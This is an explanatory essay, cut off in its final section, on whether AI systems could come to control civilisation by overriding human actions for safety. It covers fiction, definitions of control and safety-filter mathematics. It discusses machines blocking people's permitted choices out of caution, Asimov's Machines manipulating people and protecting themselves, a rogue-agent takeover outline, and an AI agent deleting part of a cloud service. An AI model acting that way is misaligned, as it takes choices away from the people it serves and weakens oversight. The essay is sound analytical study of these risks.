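# Could AI systems come to control civilisation by supervising machinery, services and human error?

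## The scenario and the argument behind it

Control by safety supervision is a scenario in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to decide what people may do because people have put them in charge of preventing accidents. It is part of the wider debate about how humans might lose control of AI, but it involves no malicious actor or attack. Governments stay in office, and each step looks like a sensible response to some danger.

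The scenario is set on an ordinary weekday a few decades from now. At seven a woman sets off for her mother's house along a road that floods. The car's sensors detect deep water ahead, and the car stops and does not respond to the accelerator. At ten an engineer in a grid control room orders a breaker closed to restore power to a dark district. The control software calculates that the line would overload and keeps the breaker open. In the hospital a doctor prescribes a painkiller far above the usual dose for a patient who has become tolerant of the drug after long treatment, but the infusion pump will not deliver it. That evening the mother, who is 86, asks her household robot for a bath as hot as she has always had it. The robot runs a lukewarm bath, and when she reaches for the tap herself, the robot shuts the valve.

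An engineer could defend every one of these refusals, but none of the people refused can override the machine. The driver probably misjudged the water. The doctor was probably right about the dose, and the mother made no mistake, since she knows the bath is hot and wants it anyway.

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a milder version of the last scene. In understaffed care homes in 2036, humanoid robots fetch coffee and change sheets. When a resident asks for a "nice and toasty" bath, the robot's software predicts the results of several possible plans and selects the safest. They think such robots will remain fiction unless someone makes them safe, which is surely right, since no care home would buy a robot that scalds people. A robot's power to refuse requests would therefore be a selling point.

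Today's robots mostly err in the other direction, by failing to refuse hazardous orders. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the RoboHarm benchmark, in which researchers gave three AI models control of real two-armed robots and repeatedly ordered them to do five hazardous tasks. The researchers recorded 22 explicit refusals on safety grounds in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task.

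### What the words mean

A supervising system is a machine that monitors what people or other machines do and can warn, correct or stop them. For example, a car may beep when it drifts out of its lane, steer itself back, or not start after the driver fails a breath test. Saying that such a machine "judges" an action unsafe means that its software compares the action's likely result with limits somebody set, and blocks the command if the result falls outside them.

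Override authority is the power to change or block a human action, whether or not the person agrees. Engineers often use "override" for the opposite case, in which a human takes control back from a machine. Declining to help with an action is different from blocking it. The NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, arrives with cooking disabled and stays out of any room its owner has marked as off limits, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report on the product. Neither limit stops the owner from cooking. But a refusal to help becomes an override in practice when the person has no other way to do the task, and an 86-year-old who cannot bathe alone is already close to that point.

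Critical infrastructure means the machinery and services whose failure quickly endangers lives or brings much else to a halt, such as power, water, transport, communications and hospitals. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) discusses AI as a "safety component" of road traffic, digital networks and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component is a part whose malfunction could endanger health or property and seriously disrupt the service. The paper accepts more autonomy for such systems only where people can monitor them, interrupt them and take over in time, and reserves high-consequence decisions for humans. The scenario describes how these roles might be reversed, with AI systems supervising people.

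### The argument in six claims

The argument has five steps and a verdict.

1. Delegation. Machines come to run or watch most critical machinery and services.
2. Override. These machines may stop human actions that they judge unsafe.
3. Expansion. This authority widens, because machines err less than people.
4. Lock-in. People lose the ability to withdraw it.
5. Aggregation. The separate authorities add up to control of a civilisation.
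6. The evaluative claim. This would cost people their self-determination, meaning their ability to decide their own course, including courses that others think mistaken, even if everyone were safer.

The first five claims form a chain, which can be less plausible than it feels even if each step is plausible. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, should give the whole chain about 33 percent (0.8⁵). Claim 6 is different because no forecast could settle it. A person might accept all five steps and still welcome the result.

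Delegation, step 1 of the argument, has the most support. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find that AI is becoming essential to managing the American energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They expect it to displace human workers gradually, which would deepen the dependence and leave fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course. As a precedent, they cite utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They worry about fragility, because power and water supplies could fail. But a society that cannot run its grid without AI has taken step 1 whether or not the AI fails.

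Factory operators are more cautious. In ETN's *Tekoäly ei saa vielä päättää teollisuusverkoissa*, a Finnish report on the networks that run industrial plants, Timo Lindfors of the IT company Advania says that AI helps to monitor these networks and plan changes, while people make the decisions. He knows of no plant in Finland where AI alters the network without human approval, and he wants any system that did so to show beforehand how it would undo a bad change. Although he argues for caution, he also says the limits will loosen as the systems prove to work, which is step 3.

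*Why Robots Observe, But Humans Still Decide* (2026), an article on the American news site Observer, opposes step 2 more firmly. It surveys robot dogs that patrol data centres, a police robot in Dubai and another that British police are testing in armed sieges, and finds that in every case the robot watches and a human decides on the response. The article calls this a shared principle, but the reason it gives is practical: language models have no grounded understanding of the physical world and can be confidently wrong about it. If that is the reason, the rule will last only until the models stop making such errors. The examples also come from guarding and policing, where a response may mean force, and few people are as protective of their right to overrule an emergency brake as they are of human control over force.

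*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) describes a general mechanism for expansion, in which institutions keep routing consequential decisions through whichever point handles them most efficiently, until authority, execution and adaptation are all concentrated there. This can happen without any model becoming malevolent. The paper offers a framework but no measurements, so it explains how step 3 could work but doesn't establish that it does.

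Lock-in could happen even if people can still switch the machine off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down and yet have no acceptable way of continuing essential services afterwards. For example, a hospital might still be able to switch a machine off but no longer have the staff who could work without it. The paper describes this as avoidable through bounded permissions and tested shutdown procedures, so it supports step 4 only as a danger.

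Aggregation is unlike the other steps in the argument. The car, the breaker, the pump and the bath tap have different makers, different rules and no common purpose, so it is far from obvious that their refusals together amount to anything like rule.

### Two early versions in fiction

Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands", published in Astounding Science Fiction in 1947, follows Underhill, a small-town dealer in clumsy household androids. Sleek black "humanoids" arrive from another planet with a Prime Directive to serve and obey, and guard men from harm. They offer every household a free trial and ask people to sign over their property in exchange for service. When Underhill drives through a stop light, a humanoid pulls him over and tells him that driving is much too dangerous for human beings and that nobody will need police once every person is "completely supervised". Soon the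 humanoids forbid people to do anything that could hurt them. They perform brain surgery on those who resist, which leaves them content. Their inventor, Sledge, built them after an earlier discovery of his led to a war that destroyed his planet. He and Underhill try to destroy the humanoids' central brain but fail.

The story does give a reason for delegation. The humanoids outclass the competition, people like the free trial, and the bank stops financing Underhill's business. Steps 2 to 5 are built into the humanoids. The Prime Directive gives them authority to override people from the first day, and they announce their own superiority, so they need no safety record to justify any expansion. Sledge designed them to withstand human interference, which ensures lock-in. One brain runs every unit on every planet, so there are no separate authorities to aggregate. Williamson dramatises claim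 6 instead, well enough that the intermediate steps are easy to miss.

Benevolent robots were already familiar to the magazine's readers. Isaac Asimov had set out his Three Laws of Robotics in 1942. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”*, Stoddard reads Williamson's story as Asimov's vision seen from another angle, not as a return to the older theme of the monstrous robot.

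In Asimov's gentler "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four vast computers called the Machines direct the world economy in 2052, one for each region. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices small faults, such as a surplus of steel and a canal two months behind schedule. He suspects the Society for Humanity, an anti-Machine group whose members hold senior posts in industry, of ignoring the Machines' instructions, and he wants to outlaw it. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, tells him this would not work, because the Machines allow for disobedience when they calculate their answers, so disobeying them changes nothing. She admits she is guessing, but she infers that the Machines cause the faults deliberately, and that each one removes an opponent from his position while hurting him as little as possible. One man, for example, loses his factory and ends up as an engineer in the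 rival plant.

Asimov takes delegation, expansion and aggregation for granted, since the Machines already run the whole economy when the story opens. He does give an argument for lock-in. The Machines apply the First Law to humanity as a whole, and because their own destruction would harm humanity, they protect themselves first. One regional official insists that his people could manage without their Machine, only less well and less quickly. If Calvin is right, he will never be able to test this. Step 2, override authority, is missing from the story. Byerley points out that the Machines have no means of enforcing anything. They block nobody and get their way through advice, so override authority may not be the only route to de facto control, which means deciding in practice what happens, whatever the law says about who is in charge. Calvin rejects claim 6 because, in her view, humanity never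 had a say in its future and was always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces it did not understand.

### How the scenario differs from its neighbours

Most public discussion of losing control to AI concerns faster and more hostile scenarios. Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports a warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that a swarm of AI agents could be six to twelve months from being able to take over the internet. Such a takeover could bring attacks on electrical grids, water systems and banks. In the supervision scenario, AI systems keep the grid running, which makes it hard to stop relying on them.

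Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's outline of a takeover by force. People hand over more and more work to AI agents, and a rogue swarm of them comes to control an AI company and the systems it builds next. Because governments and militaries depend on those systems, the swarm can seize hard power. Steckler thinks a military overthrow is unlikely. His doubts do not weaken the supervision scenario, which also involves dependence on AI but requires neither a seizure of power nor deception. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of that report, states that loss of control may occur if AI systems develop the ability to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. The pump that withholds the painkiller does not evade oversight, because it works as its manual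 describes.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, caused by a sudden event, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions interact and amplify one another over time. The supervision scenario also develops gradually, so slowness alone does not identify it. It differs because protection accumulates rather than disruption, and it ends in an orderly world where fewer people die in accidents.

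A malfunction is a different problem. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2025) recalls the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. In both, software relying on a single faulty sensor kept forcing the aircraft's nose down while the pilots fought it. Few would dispute that the software should have yielded to the pilots, but Claim 6 has to hold in the harder case, where the machine is right about the danger.

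Job loss can also leave people powerless. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how AI could displace workers until people can no longer afford basic needs. It draws on the idea of gradual disempowerment, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) develops as a slow loss of human influence. But job loss and control through supervision can each happen without the other. The woman whose car stopped at the flood may have a good job and money in the bank, and a society with no paid work left could still let its members climb mountains and take scalding baths.

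This scenario is harder to distinguish from misuse by a tyrant. A tyrant who controls the cars can keep dissidents at home, and the machines then carry out one person's will. In the supervision scenario, no single person sets the limits. They come from manufacturers, regulators, insurers and whatever the systems have learned from past accidents. But somebody chose the temperature at which the bath tap shuts off, and perhaps somebody could change it. If that person can also decide where cars may go and which districts get electricity, then a human rules the civilisation through the machines, and the machines themselves control very little.

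## What it means to be in control

Whoever chose the temperature at which the bath tap shuts off has some influence over the mother's bath, and so does the robot that closes the valve. We need a definition of control to decide which of them is in control, or whether the mother still is. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even people who write at length about losing control of AI rarely define control. They propose that being in control means being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them.

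A goal here is a state of the world that somebody wants, or a range of states any of which would do. People who want to win a lottery don't control it, because no honest method achieves that goal reliably. The definition also excludes goals that would be met whatever people did. People want the sun to rise and it does, but they don't control the sunrise. Similarly, if the robot runs a lukewarm bath every evening regardless of what the mother asks for, she is not in control of her bath, even if she likes it lukewarm.

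The definition concerns what people can get done rather than what they command, so Chin and colleagues separate the "entity" that sets a goal from the "system" it uses to reach the goal. Someone who wants a warm room is an entity, and the thermostat and heater are their system. A company or a country can be both an entity and a system, since its own people carry out the goals it sets.

### Four requirements

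To be in control, an entity must first be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. Chin and colleagues describe a tourist who hits heavy traffic on the way to the airport. He can change his route, book a later flight or call off the trip, and changing a lower-level goal may save something he cares about more. If he refuses to change anything, he may lose the whole holiday.

Second, the system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heater on if the room is too cold, then measures again. A fault in any one part breaks the loop. A truck driver may lose control because the sun blinds him, because he is too tired to react to what he sees, or because his brakes fail.

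The third requirement is enough variety of response to counter any disturbance the system meets. The idea comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's "law of requisite variety" of 1956. A heater may be too weak for a blizzard, and a thermostat that takes one reading a year is useless however strong the heater is. A system may also not do everything it could. If someone caps the heater to save fuel, the room goes cold although the heater could have warmed it. A supervising system can restrict a person in much the same way. The engineer in the grid control room knows how to restore power to the dark district, and the breaker works, but the software prevents her from closing it.

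Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. If a driver steals a delivery company's truck, the driver, not the company, controls what happens to the parcels. This requirement is in tension with the need for variety, because rules that keep the parts in line usually leave them fewer ways to respond. If a company dictated every turn, its drivers might follow instructions but deliver parcels late. For a safety supervisor, the problem would appear in emergencies that its designers did not foresee, when the action that would help might be forbidden.

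### Control of what, and by whom?

Control comes in levels, and a claim about control is always about someone in particular. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without directing each sheep. Chin and colleagues express control as a function, f(g, s), which takes a goal g and a system s and returns "yes" if the system gives a good chance of reaching the goal. For the woman whose car stopped at the flood, the function returns "no" for arriving at eight and "yes" for staying alive. If she can take another road or call her mother, it may return "yes" for most of what she wanted from the day.

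A defender of supervision can fairly say that it gives people more control over the things that matter most to them, since someone who survives the flood can set goals for another forty years. The reply has to address who decides which goals matter most. The woman trades some low-level control for more at a higher level only if she can choose between the safer car and an older one. Without that choice, she loses control at both levels.

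People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. Fake evidence is much easier to generate with AI than to check, so a court can lose control of its cases even though no AI system is running the court. In December 2025, according to Chin and colleagues, the AI agent Kiro deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Amazon's customers lost control of their services, but nobody gained it. Many organisations could lose control this way at the same time, since three companies supplied an estimated 88 percent of businesses' paid access to language models in 2025. Anyone describing a scenario in which AI systems end up in control therefore needs to show separately that people have lost control and that the machines have it.

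### The power to forbid

The law is a poor guide to who has control. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) describes a loan officer who tells a rejected applicant that there is nothing he can do. The officer has legal control, since in law he approves or denies the loan, but in practice he announces a result that a program has already produced. De facto control belongs to the program, or to whoever is behind it.

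Competition lawyers have long had to work out who really runs a company. The European Commission's *Commission Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice* (2008) attributes control to whoever is behind a controlling stake if the formal holder is only a vehicle for them. It also defines control as the possibility of decisive influence, whether or not anyone uses it. Both points apply to machines. A lending program may be only a vehicle for the bank that wrote its rules, and a car that has never overridden its driver may still have the authority to do so.

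Override authority is mostly a power to forbid. The car does not choose the woman's destination, and the pump does not choose the patient's treatment. Company law gives some reason to think that machines with a veto could still be in charge, even though people choose the ends. Global Legal Post's *European Union*, a guide to merger rules, explains decisive influence as the ability to impose or block strategic decisions. An investor with a minority of the shares may have it through a veto over the budget, the business plan or the appointment of senior managers. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* calls this "negative" sole control when only one shareholder holds such a veto. How much the veto covers matters, since a veto over the choice of office furniture would hardly count.

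Suppose a town on a river has ten possible plans for dealing with floods, and a supervising system may veto any of them but cannot propose one. If the system vetoes one plan, the council will hardly notice, because it still has nine. But if the system vetoes nine, the council adopts the tenth, and the vote may be unanimous and look like a free decision even though only one plan was left. One can measure the council's remaining choice by the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out a plan. This is the base-2 logarithm of the number of plans, which is about 3.3 for ten plans, 1 for two, and 0 for one.

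Whether the system has gained the choice that the council lost depends on how it vetoes plans. If it can pick which nine of the ten plans to block, it can decide which one is adopted. It may need fewer vetoes if the council would simply take its favourite among the plans left, because a system that can predict the council's ranking can get the third favourite adopted by blocking the top two. But if the system applies a fixed limit on expected deaths, and nine plans happen to exceed it, the council has still lost its choice even though the system hasn't selected a plan. In that case, only the person who wrote the limit could have steered the outcome, and only if they could foresee which plans it would exclude.

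The council can still get out of this by thinking of an eleventh plan. A veto decides the outcome only if nobody can add options to the list, or if the veto also covers most of what people might add. The council may also be able to do nothing, unless the system can forbid people to keep living by the river.

### Four tests of de facto control

The requirements for control suggest four questions to ask about any device, official or institution that can stop people from doing things.

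1. Who sets the limits? This is the question of whose goals the system serves.
2. Who can overrule a particular decision, in time for it to matter? Whoever can do so has the last word in the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
3. Who can change the system? Control includes resetting goals, so a person who chose the limits once and can never revise them has lost part of it.
4. Who could manage without it? Someone with another way of reaching the goal has variety to spare and can walk away.

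We do not test for alignment separately. It is hard to tell from outside whether the machine's limits or a person's wishes decide what happens while the two agree, and when they disagree, we can tell by asking the second question.

If the people subject to a system can do all four things, the system is their tool. If another person or body sets the limits and can change them, they have power over those people through the system. Humans have lost control only when no human can in practice overrule the system, change it or do without it, and it then makes little difference that a human once set the limits. Most real cases fall between these.

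| | Who sets the limits | Who can overrule a decision | Who can change the system | Who could manage without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuse | Manufacturers and electricians, under wiring standards | Nobody, once the wire melts | The householder, by fitting another | Anyone willing to risk a fire |
| Automatic reactor shutdown | Engineers and the nuclear regulator | Nobody, in the seconds it takes | The operating company, with the regulator's consent | The grid, if it has other power stations |
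| Lifeguard | The pool's owner, and the lifeguard's own judgement | The pool's manager | The owner | Most swimmers on most days |
| Air traffic controller | Aviation authorities | The pilot, in an emergency | Governments and aviation authorities | Pilots in quiet airspace, but not at a busy airport |
| Independent central bank | The legislature, and often the bank itself | Usually nobody | The legislature, by changing the law | Hardly any modern economy |

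People cannot overrule a fuse or a reactor shutdown in the moment, so both do badly on the second test. But a fuse has little control over people, because it blocks one narrow kind of event and the householder can replace it later. If people cannot overrule a machine in the moment, that is only weak evidence that it controls them. Engineers often design machines this way on purpose, because a shutdown that had to wait for people to agree would not protect them. The lifeguard has aims and opinions and can order anyone out of the water, but he controls very little, because a swimmer can complain to the manager or go to another pool.

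An air traffic controller has much more power. At a busy airport, no aircraft may take off without clearance, and airlines could not operate there without the service. But the controller doesn't choose where anyone flies, and can refuse or delay a particular movement without ruling out the journey. Passengers can mostly still go where they want, though they lose some control over when.

Of these cases, the central bank comes closest to the scenario. The government cannot overrule it on interest rates, which affect every mortgage and most jobs. Legislatures gave central banks this power because they expected specialists to make fewer mistakes than politicians facing an election. In most countries they could take it back by passing a law. The European Central Bank's mandate, however, is set out in the European Union's treaties, which can be amended only if every member state agrees, so the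 legal power to change the system is hard to use in practice. Central banks offer some support to sceptics about the scenario, because societies have kept a good deal of control over them for decades by appointing governors for limited terms and making them explain their decisions, even though nobody can overrule them day to day.

The bath robot case differs from all of these. The mother has lost control over her bath because she did not set the limit, can't overrule or change it, and cannot bathe alone. But the manufacturer could presumably raise the limit with a software update, so by these tests control has passed to the manufacturer, not the robot. Machines would hold control only if the manufacturer lost it too. Chin and colleagues describe one way this can begin, in which an organisation buys an expensive AI system, later wants different goals, and finds that replacing the system would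 cost too much.

### Three ways of being disempowered

Losing control of one's bath is a much smaller loss than losing control of a civilisation, so it helps to have names for the different losses. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) examines scenarios in which AI systems seize power from humans, and distinguishes three things that humans might suffer as a result.

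Domination is being subject to a power that one doesn't control and that can interfere in one's choices, even if it never does. Bales uses the word for illegitimate power over others, and borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen to show that power over people can be legitimate. An honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good, and it would be odd to say that she disempowers them. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good life, for instance because people can't get food or shelter or form friendships. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. It would not occur under a human dictator, because a human would still be shaping events.

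The supervision scenario fits these categories awkwardly, because Bales assumes that the AI systems actively seek power and do not care about human flourishing. Supervising systems do not seek power, and they stop people for the people's own benefit or for the safety of others. On one view that Bales discusses, power exercised for another's benefit is not domination. But the mother never agreed to a cool bath, whereas the coach had her players' consent. Bales also suggests that legitimacy may depend on whether those who hold power could use it without responding to the interests of the people under it. By that standard the scenario does involve domination, because the valve stays shut whatever the mother argues. The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of domination, which holds that unchecked power is wrong in itself, supports the same conclusion.

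Incapacitation poorly describes most of what happens, since people in the scenario have food, homes and friends, and they live longer. It does apply to those for whom danger is part of a good life, such as mountaineers, and perhaps to everyone if there are enough refusals. If the aggregation step holds, the scenario ends in disenfranchisement. Bales thinks AI systems with narrow goals would have little reason to steer civilisation, and a pump that limits doses has a very narrow goal. However, he adds in a footnote that many such systems might cumulatively disenfranchise people without aiming to. The supervision scenario depends largely on this possibility, which Bales leaves aside because modelling it would take a separate paper.

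### Can a machine without aims control anything?

A sceptic may object that describing machines as being in control is only a figure of speech. On this view, a thing with no aims of its own, such as a pump or a locked door, can carry out somebody's control or get in somebody's way, but it can't be in control.

This section's opening definition partly supports the sceptic. Chin and colleagues say that a thermostat sets no goals of its own, so it can only be a system in the service of an entity. The same must hold for a fuse or a simple infusion pump. But they allow more autonomous AI systems to count as entities if their behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, and they don't require consciousness. They treat companies the same way, since people say that a company wants to expand without supposing that it has feelings. Bales considers a stricter standard, on which a machine has goals only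 if it can "give a damn", in the philosopher John Haugeland's phrase, which requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales thinks this challenge should shift people's views somewhat but is not decisive, because AI systems may pursue goals in a weaker sense that is enough to cause the trouble.

Even if the sceptic is right about machines, people may lose power to systems that have no aim of ruling them. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested this in simulated grid worlds where an AI assistant helped one person while a bystander was present. When the assistant could intervene directly, the bystander ended up disempowered in 96 percent of the generated layouts if it worked from the person's inferred goal, and in 27 percent if it tried to maximise the person's empowerment. Rates in the other conditions fell between these. Although grid worlds are far simpler than real towns,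 the result is evidence that an assistant can disempower someone without wanting to. It is weaker evidence about machines with no objective, because these assistants had one. In a passage quoted by *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that whole societies could lose their influence without any coordinated power-seeking by AI.

A supervising system would have de facto control, in one sense, if nobody could any longer revise its limits. The deed of a charitable trust can have the same kind of control. A founder may write into the deed that the money must go to the upkeep of a canal. A century later, the founder is dead and the canal is dry, but if no court will vary the deed, the trustees still cannot spend the money on anything else. The deed, rather than the trustees, determines how the money can be used, although neither the deed nor the dead founder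 has any aims.

The objection is stronger against the charge of domination because, as Bales points out, nobody is dominated unless someone dominates them. If supervising systems are not agents of any kind, either the people behind them dominate everyone else or nobody does. Incapacitation and disenfranchisement don't require anyone to dominate, because people can lose the ability to shape their lives or their civilisation without anyone else gaining it.

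## How a machine overrules a human action

A car that detects deep water ahead can stop and ignore the accelerator, but it can also respond much less forcefully. People who argue about whether machines should overrule drivers often have different devices in mind, so it helps to rank the possible responses by severity.

| Grade | What the car does at the flood | What the driver can still do |
|---|---|---|
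| Inform | Displays the depth of the water | Anything |
| Warn | Sounds an alarm | Anything |
| Resist | Pushes the accelerator back against her foot | Press harder |
| Correct | Brakes somewhat harder than she does | Steer, and choose her speed below some limit |
| Take over | Brakes to a halt whatever she does, then returns control | Nothing until the car has stopped |
| Lock out | Will not drive towards the water at all | Take another road, or walk |

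Some fighter jets have a system that takes over to keep them from hitting the ground, and some cars won't start if the driver fails a breath test. Taking over or locking the operator out gives a machine override authority only if the operator cannot undo what it does. A machine that informs, warns or resists leaves the decision with the operator.

Speed assistance in European cars shows why that condition matters. The European Commission's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe* lists four designs for a system that all new cars must have from July 2024. Two warn the driver with a sound or a vibration, one pushes back through the pedal, and one slows the car by itself. In every design the driver can overrule the system by pressing the pedal a little harder, so even the one that slows the car has no override authority. The European Commission's *Commission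 Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) also lets her switch the system off, though it comes back on each time she starts the car.

A warning can also have more influence than its place in the table suggests. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to advise a simulated driver, also a language model, whenever the driver's intended action looked unsafe. One version of the driver took advice only if it seemed urgent. In a recorded run, the adviser stressed the danger to this driver and put the recommended action in capital letters. The driver reached the goal safely in 42 percent of runs, compared with 26 percent without advice. People may respond differently from simulated drivers, but Asimov's Machines also exercised control through advice.

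### The safety filter

To correct a driver or take over from her, a machine needs a rule for when to act. It must act before the failure becomes unavoidable, because nothing can keep a car that reaches the water's edge at speed from going in. Engineers therefore use a safety filter, a control program that passes on an operator's commands but alters or replaces any that would lead to a defined failure.

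Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, divide a filter into three parts: a fallback plan designed only to avoid failure, a monitor that checks whether that plan would still work after each command, and an intervention scheme that changes any command that fails the check. The driver may therefore go closer to the water as long as braking afterwards would still keep them out of it.

The state, x, is a list of numbers describing the situation, such as the car's position and speed. The command, u, is what the driver does with the wheel and pedals. The function f(x, u) gives the state a moment later. The designers supply a margin function, g(x), which measures how far the state is from failure. (Here g is a distance, not the goal it stood for in the definition of control.) For the flooded road, g could be the number of metres between the bumper and the water, turning negative once the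 car is in the water. The failure set, the states the designers have declared unacceptable, contains every state where g(x) is below zero.

The filter also has to recognise states in which nothing has gone wrong yet but something is bound to. For this it uses the safety value, V, which Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, define as follows:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

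V(x) is the smallest margin the car will have from now on if it is driven as safely as possible. In the equation, this is the smaller of the current margin and the smallest margin still to come after the best available command. V appears on both sides because the same reasoning applies at every later moment. The safe set consists of the states where V(x) is at least zero, from which the system can still avoid the failure set.

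Suppose the woman is driving straight towards the water at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and her car can brake at 8 m/s². The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate, so she needs 400/16 = 25 m. When the water is 60 m away, V is 35, because the best possible driver would stop with 35 m to spare. V falls to zero at 25 m and to −5 at 20 m, where the car is still dry and the driver unhurt, but braking can no longer keep the car out of the water.

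Engineers can work out V on paper for a car on a straight road, but not for most real machines. The standard numerical methods handle about six continuous variables at most, according to Oh and colleagues, and engineers who need more train a neural network to approximate V. Because V is then an estimate, the boundary of the safe set is too.

### Late and hard, or early and gentle

Two filters with the same V can feel very different to the driver. A last-resort filter does nothing while V is above zero. When V reaches zero, it replaces the driver's command with the safest one available. On the flooded road, she would notice nothing until she was 25 m from the water, when the car would brake as hard as it could.

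Engineers call this design "least restrictive" because it leaves the driver alone for as long as possible. But the safest command is usually an extreme one, such as full braking. Switching suddenly between ordinary and extreme commands makes a machine jittery, as Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. The filter also ignores what the driver was trying to do, so the fallback plan replaces all her commands even if she was already braking and steering sensibly.

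A control-barrier filter picks the permitted command closest to the driver's own. In Oh and colleagues' version, a command is permitted if the safety value after it is at least γ times the value before it, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. They set γ to 0.7, so no single command could use up more than 30 percent of the remaining safety value, and their filter acted 30 times a second. On the flooded road, with those settings, a driver who held her speed would feel the first light braking about 27 m from the water, and it would build to nearly full force over about a third of a second. With γ at 0.9, braking would start about 32 m away and build more slowly, because a higher γ makes the filter interfere more but gives a smoother ride.

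The formulas also take for granted several things that a real filter has to be given. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, lists up-to-date estimates of the state with justified error bounds, a corrective action that is actually possible, a fallback in case the calculation fails, and rules for returning control. Bad estimates can be deadly, as they were in the Boeing 737 MAX. The rules for returning control get less attention, but without them the human stays locked out after the machine takes over.

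### How caution shrinks the permitted zone

The braking rate of 8 m/s² was the designer's assumption. A more cautious designer might assume 4 m/s², because some owners have worn tyres and roads near floods are wet. The car then needs 400/8 = 50 m to stop, so a last-resort filter steps in at 50 m rather than 25. A driver 40 m from the water may do about 25 m/s under the first assumption but only 18 m/s under the second. The more cautious assumption shrinks her permitted zone, although the road, the car and her skill have not changed.

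The cautious designer may well be right. On a wet road the car might brake at only 4 m/s², and a filter that assumed 8 would let the driver go into the water. But unless the filter can measure grip, it has to assume the same braking for every car and road, so it will overrule a driver with good tyres on a dry road earlier than necessary.

Delay further reduces the driver's freedom. A computer updates its commands in steps, and a car may cross the boundary of the safe set between one step and the next. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, fixes this by having the filter also act in every state from which the machine could cross the boundary within one step. The calculation assumes that the ordinary controller does the worst thing it can during that step, so the filter has to treat a human controller as though she were trying to crash.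 At ten updates a second, the filter intervenes only about 2 m earlier for our driver, but at one update a second it intervenes at least 20 m earlier.

The filter also has to look far enough ahead. If it looks one second ahead, it lets her get within 16 m of the water, because a car braking from 20 m/s travels 16 m in the first second. By then she cannot stop in time. If it looks two seconds ahead, it acts at 24 m. If it looks two and a half seconds ahead or more, it acts at 25 m, because the car has stopped by then. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) say in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that V settles in this way for many systems of interest.

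Outside mechanics, the safe set may not settle as the filter's horizon gets longer. Suppose a retired man has 60,000 dollars in savings and draws 1,000 a month, and a filter on his bank account treats running out of money as failure. With a one-year horizon, he can spend 48,000 on a boat. With a five-year horizon, he can't buy anything. With a ten-year horizon, he is already outside the safe set, though he has done nothing rash. The only natural horizon is the rest of his life, and nobody knows how long that will be.

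Assumptions about other people can shrink the zone to nothing. Suppose the designer assumes that anyone standing along a street might step into the road. If the nearest person who could do so is 5 m ahead, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² can travel at no more than about 9 m/s, or 32 km/h. If the designer assumes braking of only 4 m/s², the limit falls to 23 km/h. If somebody might step out right in front of the bumper, the only safe speed is zero. Every driver relies on people mostly staying on the pavement, but a filter that has to rule out every collision includes that assumption only if the designer adds it.

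In Bajcsy and Fisac's version of the safety value, the machine picks its best strategy against a "virtual adversary", which stands for the worst thing the human might do. The designer decides which human actions to consider, from everything physically possible to only what is reasonable. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that engineers without good models of people have usually assumed the worst and ended up with overcautious machines. But they also see a benefit in pessimism, because a machine that allows for unlikely behaviour also allows for people whose habits are rare in the training data.

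Filters can also err by allowing unsafe actions. In a simulated driving test by Pandya and colleagues, a filter trained on text descriptions of the road recognised only 56 percent of the actions from which its own recovery plan then failed. Still, when a designer is worried about blame, most of the assumptions described here make the filter act earlier, and their effects add up. A filter designed for weak brakes, ten updates a second and a sensor error of up to 5 m acts at about 57 m, more than twice the distance a good car needs on a dry road.

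### What 83 drivers felt

Researchers can partly test whether people mind being corrected. Oh and colleagues, from Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute, put 83 people in a racing simulator with a real steering wheel and pedals. The participants drove a BMW around the Silverstone circuit and tried to overtake a slower Mazda. Leaving the track or touching the other car counted as failure.

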